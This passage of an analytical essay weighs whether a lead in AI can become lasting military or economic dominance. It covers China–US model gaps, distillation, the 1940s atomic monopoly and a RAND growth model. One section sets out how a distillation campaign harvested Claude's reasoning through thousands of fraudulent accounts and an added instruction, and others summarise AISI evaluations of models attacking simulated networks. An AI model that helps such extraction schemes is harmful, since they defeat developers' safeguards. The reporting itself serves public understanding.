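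A similar limit applies to command. The study predicts that mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them, will survive AI rather than give way to a single machine general or to swarms that take no orders. Units at the front know things that headquarters does not, and vice versa. AI makes both more capable without removing that difference. If this is right, one superior system at headquarters is not enough, and the leading state has to get AI into units at every level.

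### Why armed forces take years to absorb a technology

Electricity is the usual example of how long a new technology can take to raise productivity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but most of the productivity gain in American factories came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

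Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply this history to war in *Engines of Power*. They argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect armed forces broadly but late, and partly by improving the civilian economy. The military benefit goes mainly to states with a strong industrial base in the technology, which may not be the states that invented it. They expect AI to follow the same pattern. A paper by OpenAI agrees that general-purpose advances and long-run economic changes have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If so, looking for a wonder weapon may be the wrong way to think about AI, and a lead of a few months in the best model is a poor guide to who will be stronger in twenty years.

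*National Power After AI* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Blitzkrieg as a new way of organising an army around motor vehicles and radios. France also had vehicles and radios in 1940, so Germany's victory suggests that differences in organisation can be decisive between countries with similar technology. A leader in AI could therefore lose its advantage to a follower that reorganises faster. If the leader is six months ahead but takes five years to put a given AI capability into service, a rival that takes four years will have it in service six months earlier.

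China's armed forces show some of the obstacles to building a military advantage with AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals connected with the Chinese military. Xi Jinping has set the military three steps: mechanisation, which provides modern weapons in quantity; "informatisation", which connects the weapons and draws digital data from them; and "intelligentisation", which uses AI to manage the data and automate the weapons. Each step builds on the one before, and the aim is a world-class military by mid-century. The articles report scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI, and raise concerns about hidden backdoors and new kinds of error in decision-making.

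Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what China's military does. Still, some of its writers are ambitious, including a professor at the National University of Defense Technology who hopes that AI will create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

The United States also faces difficulties in using military AI. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that it will have poor communications or none in most future operations. AI that depends on a distant data centre would be of little use to a unit that cannot reach it. Daniels also treats acquiring military AI as a separate task from getting service members to trust it and use it responsibly. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, count at least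 five races with China and treat bringing AI into national security organisations as a separate race from inventing it. This is consistent with Mitre's earlier warning to the Senate about wonder weapons, since such a weapon is a possibility to prepare for and slow adoption may still be more likely.

But the delay might be shorter with AI than with electricity. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might write new doctrine, design training and run exercises in simulation. A leader might even keep its existing army as it is and build a separate robotic force that needs few soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that beyond 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of a war, and that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. If so, fear of defeat would push governments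 to adopt AI quickly. They would still have to build the robots, test them and decide how far to trust them, and a rival under the same pressure would be doing the same.

### Victory without control

Even if the leader overcame all this and won a decisive victory on the battlefield, it might still not get what it wanted. Like Mateusz, Weisiger cites Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States did not fail for lack of military strength. American troops reached Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years.

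Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem. It can spread confusion and make people distrust even genuine messages, but he denies that any message would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People might resist more fiercely if they suspected that a conqueror's AI had written whatever favoured the conqueror. Nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Weisiger infers that even a reliable nuclear monopoly, which he thinks highly unlikely, might not let a country win ordinary international disputes.

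These cases count most against a leader that wants to govern other countries. Stopping a rival's AI programme is a narrower aim, and Iraq offers a more encouraging precedent for it. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme and destroyed much of its chemical arsenal while Saddam Hussein remained in power. But other governments could not be sure that nothing was left, and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had such weapons helped cause the 2003 invasion. A country that tried to police AI worldwide would face similar doubts, because although large data centres are easy to see, software is much easier to copy and hide than a chemical plant.

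AI could also make an occupation easier to sustain. Machines that patrol streets and watch the population would reduce the number of soldiers a conqueror had to risk, and casualties were one reason the American public turned against the war in Iraq. We can't tell from past occupations how well a population could resist such machines. Weisiger's argument is more likely to hold where the conqueror needs people's cooperation, for example to run an economy or a loyal local government, than where it only wants to stop them from building something.

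### Leads in different fields

A country may also lead in one part of AI and trail in another. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, and identifies five mechanisms through which it could change the power of the United States or China:

- economic growth and productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
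- misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Only one of the five is directly military, and they might not all favour the same country. A state could gain new weapons from AGI while also losing control of it or suffering political upheaval at home.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Kahl distinguishes four areas in which a country can lead: developing the best models, controlling chips and data centres, influencing the technology that the rest of the world uses, and integrating AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper systems around the world and gains ground in putting AI into machines and infrastructure.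 He thinks the Trump administration made this more likely in December 2025, when it decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

Kahl's forecast fits the RAND study's emphasis on quantity. If large numbers of cheap robots can offset better ones, a country with somewhat weaker AI models but stronger manufacturing could hold its own in a conventional war. *Against racing to AGI* notes that losing the race is much less frightening if AI gives no one a decisive advantage, because the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least if they act together, and they may catch up in time.

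Aschenbrenner sets superintelligence apart from other fields. In Situational Awareness he writes that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance, but not if it fell behind in superintelligence. If superintelligence could rapidly improve chips, robots and factories, a lead in models would carry over into all of them, and the contests Kahl treats as separate would become one. They were still separate when Kahl wrote. American companies controlled about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%, yet he found the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for many practical tasks.

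## How long AI leads last

By most measurements published in 2026, the best Chinese AI models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Many of these measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through services their developers control. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

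Three organisations supply most of the figures. Epoch AI, a research institute, has made several comparisons and adds new ones to its page *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The third is AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026).

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
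|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks only, to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

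### How the measurements work

Epoch's general comparison uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The average gap between the two dates was four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the estimates Epoch made by resampling the scores. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap was six months.

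Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the stricter test. It scored 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so it was at least five months behind when it came out. The lag then grew daily until a better open model appeared.

A single company's lead can be much shorter. OpenAI lost the top place in Epoch AI's published scores to Google in November 2025, regained it in December, lost it again in February and regained it in March. Google held it for 23 days the first time and 14 days the second. In the last three changes, the new leader was ahead by about one point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores. But American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch.

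CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks that CAISI had chosen in advance, and V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI scored the models with a method from exam research that treats models as students and tasks as questions, so a model's chance of success depends on its ability relative to the task's difficulty. Each additional 200 points on CAISI's ability scale roughly triples a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

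CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, but The Decoder points to an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed about the same.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known set of science questions and 3 points behind on one mathematics competition, but 34 points behind on a private software test and 39 points behind on hacking challenges. This helps explain why some reports say the gap has almost disappeared. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% and called the gap "effectively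 closed". In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench test, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an earlier figure of this kind, a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, as evidence against the Durable Lead Assumption. Such percentages are weak evidence of how many months ahead a model is. Two models near the maximum score on a test will have similar scores even if one got there many months earlier.

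Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. But it cautions that people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside hosting services, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

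### The gap in cyber capability

Cyber capability matters more than general test scores for turning a lead into dominance, since a cyberattack needs no new factories. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, and had them attack simulated computer networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched American models from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the networks, gaps of about four and seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

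AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

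On cyber tasks, however, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company if someone gave it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious result, in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

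### What public models cannot show

These figures all describe how far behind the follower was, which may differ from how long it will take to catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the level of February's American models in June, a backward-looking gap of four months. But nobody could have known then how long Zhipu would need to match the American models from April. A state deciding whether to use its lead needs the forward-looking figure, which is a forecast.

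The measurements also leave out secret models. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, so its estimate may understate the true gap. If an American company holds back a finished model for six months while a Chinese rival releases its models immediately, a public gap of four months means a real gap of ten. A Chinese company or government project might also have a secret model, which could make the true gap smaller than the public one. Public releases are therefore least informative about a leader that stops releasing its best systems, which is the case that believers in a decisive advantage worry about most.

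### How followers catch up

Followers start with much less computing power than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay examines whether followers can make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. A new method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leader, because a method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged.

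Followers can learn a leader's methods by reading publications, talking to its researchers or hiring its staff. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learns a method still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving its own. Staff and ideas also flow from followers to leaders, which generally pay more.

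Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, favours followers more clearly. Epoch's essay guesses that it can cut the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation is less useful when the new model is very small, and it can't fully replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report named seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes how the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, worked:

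1. Operators sent requests from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, at a peak of nearly three million a day.
2. They added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered.
3. Alibaba used the written reasoning to train its own Qwen models.

Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from this campaign between May and July 2026, over nine times the combined total it had reported in February for three companies.

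In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99%. The remaining data may still be enough to distil a model. Epoch's essay says that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. A cut of 90 to 99% would have left MiniMax with 1 to 10 billion. This comparison is rough, because newer models may need more data than R1 did, and tokens that contain hidden reasoning are more useful for training than ordinary answers.

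These figures all come from Anthropic, which wants stronger rules against distillation. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Reuters got no immediate comment from Z.ai. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

A leader can also guard some abilities more closely than others. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract the cyber skills of Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too hard to get past and turned to an older model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattack than at other tasks, which would fit this account.

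Theft of a model's parameters would be far more damaging. The thief could immediately run the full model on its own chips without any training. It would still need the leader's methods, data and computing power to build the next model, so theft could close the gap for one generation and leave the thief behind again a few months later.

### What keeps a lead open

Computing power is harder to copy than a method. Epoch's essay predicts that export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China will keep the gap between the United States and China from narrowing much over two or three years. Its forecast beyond that is less certain, since China may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to make better ones.

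In November 2026 the controls seemed to be having more effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed new models because it could get fewer advanced chips, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia. The article estimates that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow from three to six months to nine months if stronger defences against distillation also hold. This projection comes from a trade publication and relies partly on an index that had just changed its methods.

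A lead is harder to keep when there are many followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Measures that hold back Zhipu may do little to hold back DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's Chinese-made chips. Only one follower has to catch up, and if it releases its model openly, all the others can use it.

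The American lead has therefore been short but persistent. Chinese developers have matched each American model within months, which is consistent with *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, but by then American companies have usually released a better one. Whether a country can turn such a lead into lasting dominance depends on how quickly it can use the lead. If it needs two years to put a capability to military use, a seven-month lead will be too short, even if it is repeatedly renewed. If it needs only six weeks, as it might for a cyberattack, every new model could give it another chance to act before its rivals catch up.

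### Whether automated research would widen the gap

The gap might grow if AI did more of the research. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do research, so Epoch's essay predicts that automation will favour the companies that already have the most computing power. In April 2026 it described the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and predicted that this would change within a few years.

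In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used Claude's own ratings to calculate that figure, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic also reported in September that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose research tasks have to be done one after another, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the original time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the total time. Real research is less rigid, since Claude also helps with work that people lead and many projects run in parallel. But experiments take computing time whoever designs them, so the speed of research can rise much more slowly than AI's share of the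 work.

The acceleration might also feed itself. Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster, and the extra progress produces AI that adds another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at 20%. If each round instead added more than the one before, progress would keep accelerating until something, such as a shortage of chips, held it back. To know which case we are in, we would need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. A rise in the share of research led by AI doesn't measure this.

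Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would not lengthen the lead if followers sped up just as much. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, say their models already speed up their research.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had a much longer lead, as the only country with the atomic bomb. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The US government has since declassified the size of its stockpile in those years. The 1945 figure is for the end of the year, and the others are for mid-year.

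| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

The United States could have done less than the early figures suggest. In mid-1948 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs in parts, and it took 39 men more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. The stockpile became large only in the last year or so of the monopoly, so turning the invention into a usable force took up most of the four-year lead.

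Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if a country not firmly allied with the United States began to make atomic weapons, a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy that country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, said in 1948 that the Western powers should present their demands to the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

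Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test, when the Soviet Union still had only a handful of bombs. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. President Truman publicly rejected the idea a week later and called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The Air Force then suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if someone gave him the order.

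The United States held back partly on moral grounds and partly because its commanders doubted that an attack would win the war. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had shrunk its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so the Soviet army could threaten America's allies even though it could not reach America.

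The United States didn't gain much by bargaining with its atomic monopoly either. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs, but only after an international authority had taken control of atomic energy and begun inspections. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had theirs. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. Truman sent bombers to Britain that weren't fitted to carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade eleven months later.

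American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would get a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and their first bomb was a close copy. Even so, they needed four years, until 1949, largely because they had to find uranium and build the plants to process it. A lack of chips may similarly slow followers in AI, who can learn a method quickly but still be unable to use it at scale.

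The comparison supports the sceptics in one respect. The United States didn't turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance, even though a monopoly is a larger advantage than a lead of several months and the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China today has hundreds of nuclear weapons, so an American attempt to disarm it would be far more dangerous than an attack on the Soviet Union would have been in 1948.

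But some of the obstacles of the 1940s might not apply to AI. A bomb needed scarce plutonium and a bomber to deliver it, whereas a company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips. American restraint was also partly the choice of one democratic government, and another government with the same lead might have acted differently. For Truman, the alternative to restraint was killing millions of people. Even Groves's narrower idea of destroying only the rival's programme would have meant bombing another country in peacetime. A cyberattack on a rival's data centres might kill nobody, so a government that would never order a bombing might still order a cyberattack.

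## Whether economic growth can make a lead permanent

A leader that could outgrow its rival might not need to attack it. In the past, growth has not preserved a technological lead for long. Britain lost its lead in machinery, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors, as other countries copied and improved the technology. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what would have to be different about AGI for an early lead to grow instead.

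Sytsma calls a lead that feeds on itself in this way a decisive economic advantage. It depends on the direction in which the gap is moving, so a leader that is 10% richer and pulling away may have one, while a leader that is three times as rich but losing ground does not. Sytsma's report describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in its opening pages, but its conclusion says that conditions can change and that a follower could in principle recover. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because the model covers only 20 years.

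### How the model works

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can do. It follows three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, x, is how much more the leader gets out of each unit of labour, human or AI.
- The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labour the leader has put to work for each person.
- The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

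Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, a gap of 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that had three times as much would then have nine times as much.

Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

- change in x = φ + λ_x·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
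- change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- change in h = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly, y is the technology gap plus the deployment gap, or the technology gap plus the hardware gap when hardware is scarce. If investment responds slowly, y starts at only 70% of that sum and rises to the full amount as the leader builds more of the ordinary factories and equipment that its AI can use.

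| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| λ_x | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if rivals copy, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λ_z | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
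| λ_h | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves from using AI more widely | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads the leader to use more AI | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much of the leader's extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

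A negative λ of −0.15 means that, without other forces, the gap would halve in a little under five years.

Hardware is "scarce" in this model when the leader's advantage in deployment is larger than its advantage in hardware. A leader with enormous data centres would still count as short of hardware if its rival's were just as large and it tried to use more AI than the rival. By Kahl's figures, American companies have about seven times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, so the United States would run short only if it tried to use more than seven times as much AI as China.

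 Put simply, the American lead in chips is large enough to support a large lead in using AI.

### When a gap grows by itself

The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. What happens next depends on whether the gaps feed each other faster than the follower closes them. Sytsma's "stable gap" case shows how this works. Suppose first that hardware is plentiful:

1. Better technology makes the leader use more AI, while the follower catches up by 15% of the deployment gap a year. The two forces balance when the deployment gap is 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7 times the technology gap.
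2. Wider use improves the leader's technology, while the follower copies 15% of the technology gap a year. A deployment gap of that size can support a technology gap 0.2/0.15 times as large, or about 3.6 times the one in step 1.

Each trip around the loop widens the gap. If both λs are negative, the gap grows when βρ is greater than λ_x·λ_z. Here βρ is 0.08 and λ_x·λ_z is 0.0225, and the gap (in logarithms) doubles about every five years.

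If hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. It must first turn its extra income into data centres, which makes the loop much weaker. A technology gap supports a hardware gap only half as large, which supports only two thirds of the original technology gap. The gap grows only if βμ is greater than λ_x·(λ_h + μ). Here βμ is 0.01 and the other side is 0.015, so the gap shrinks, but slowly, with a half-life of about 32 years. A leader that started twice as rich would still be 1.4 times as rich after three decades.

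With these numbers, a leader that starts with plentiful hardware later runs short of it, because its use of AI grows much faster than its data centres. Its hardware gap would settle at only about 0.3 times its deployment gap. The leader's advantage therefore ends up shrinking slowly, even though this case passes the first test easily.

Scarce hardware doesn't always keep the gap from growing. In another of Sytsma's cases, the follower catches up faster (all three λs are −0.2), but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. Then βμ is 0.09 against 0.02, and the gap grows despite the shortage. The leader turns its profits into data centres faster than the follower can respond, so the shortage protects the leader. But this requires an extraordinary amount of learning from use. With β at 0.9, a leader that runs twice as much AI as its rival would improve its technology by 87% a year relative to the rival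 from that experience alone, before any copying. In the stable-gap case, the figure is 15%.

A positive λ_x represents an intelligence explosion and makes the gap grow almost regardless of the other parameters. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a simple test for the software part of such an explosion is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality. It reports that estimates from past research are consistent with either answer.

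### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the parameters at random from the ranges in the table. Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income per person by year 20, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, on average over those 20 years. In an earlier report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimated a growth advantage of at least 25 points by 2045 for economies where AI agents make up 90% or more of the research workforce, compared with economies where AI remains a tool.

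The remaining runs diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. This counts as a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition, but the United States already produces more than twice as much per person as China, and that has not given it control over China.

A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached it rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year head start. But the share of runs that converged stayed at about a fifth, because in the equations the size of the initial gap doesn't affect whether the feedback is strong enough to widen it.

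Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove the growth in another 80, and learning from deployment drove it in the other two, without a hardware shortage. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the gap. According to Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, some took as little as three years, and the typical run without an explosion took 14.5 years.

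### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The simulations treat every value of λ_x between −0.30 and 0.50 as equally likely. Since 62.5% of that range is positive, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an intelligence explosion simply because of the range Sytsma chose. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who accepts everything else in the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time if they put the chance of an explosion at 10%, and about 42% of the time if they put it at 50%. We can't learn much from the headline shares without knowing how likely an explosion is, and the model takes that likelihood as an input.

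The ranges for β and ρ matter too. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no precedent for estimating them, and draws each from between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25. When hardware is plentiful, it has to exceed another product that, without an explosion, can never be larger than 0.108. Most draws therefore pass that test, and a shortage of hardware is the main thing keeping the gap from exploding.

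The top of the range for λ_x comes from a rough calculation. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research made this four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. The calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, but the leading Chinese developers are months behind and say that AI is already speeding up their work. It also gives a fixed amount by which the leader pulls away each year. The model instead multiplies λ_x by the existing gap, so a leader twice as far ahead pulls away twice as fast, which the calculation does not show.

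The technology gap could still widen if both blocs automated their research, as long as progress kept accelerating. But the model keeps λ_x constant for 20 years, so progress never stops accelerating.

It also assumes that the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however wide the gap is. A country far behind usually has more to copy and more reason to do so. Sytsma accepts in a footnote that if catching up became faster as the gap widened, fewer combinations of parameters would lead to divergence, and gaps that now grow without limit would level off at a very large but finite size. That could still leave the leader dominant, but the size of the final gap would depend on how strongly the follower responds.

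The follower also can't find allies, because the model contains only two blocs. It leaves out trade in goods, changes in institutions and loss of control over AI. It measures income per person, which doesn't by itself show which bloc is more powerful. Luxembourg, for example, has a higher income per person than the United States but is much less powerful. Sytsma describes the results as an account of economic conditions and leaves open whether a richer bloc could turn its wealth into political or military control.

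### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap from reaching a hundredfold by year 20 when it otherwise would have.

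| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one.

The policy does poorly against an explosion partly because of how Sytsma represents it. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, but λ_x ranges up to 0.50 in the explosions, so in most runs AI research keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that cut off nearly all of the leader's chips might lower λ_x much further. The better results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

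Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Against an explosion, strong denial worked about 25% of the time when it began early, roughly twice as often as when it began at the fivefold gap. But without an explosion, strong denial at the fivefold gap succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

It's also unclear how a follower could carry out full-stack denial. The United States pursues a similar policy toward China, and can do so because it and its allies control much of the chip supply. A follower would need control over something the leader could not quickly replace. China has some leverage of this kind because it refines most of the world's rare earths, but a leader that is five times as rich and has very capable AI might find substitutes.

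### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, asks in the institute's paper *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a leader in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. He calls the paper speculative.

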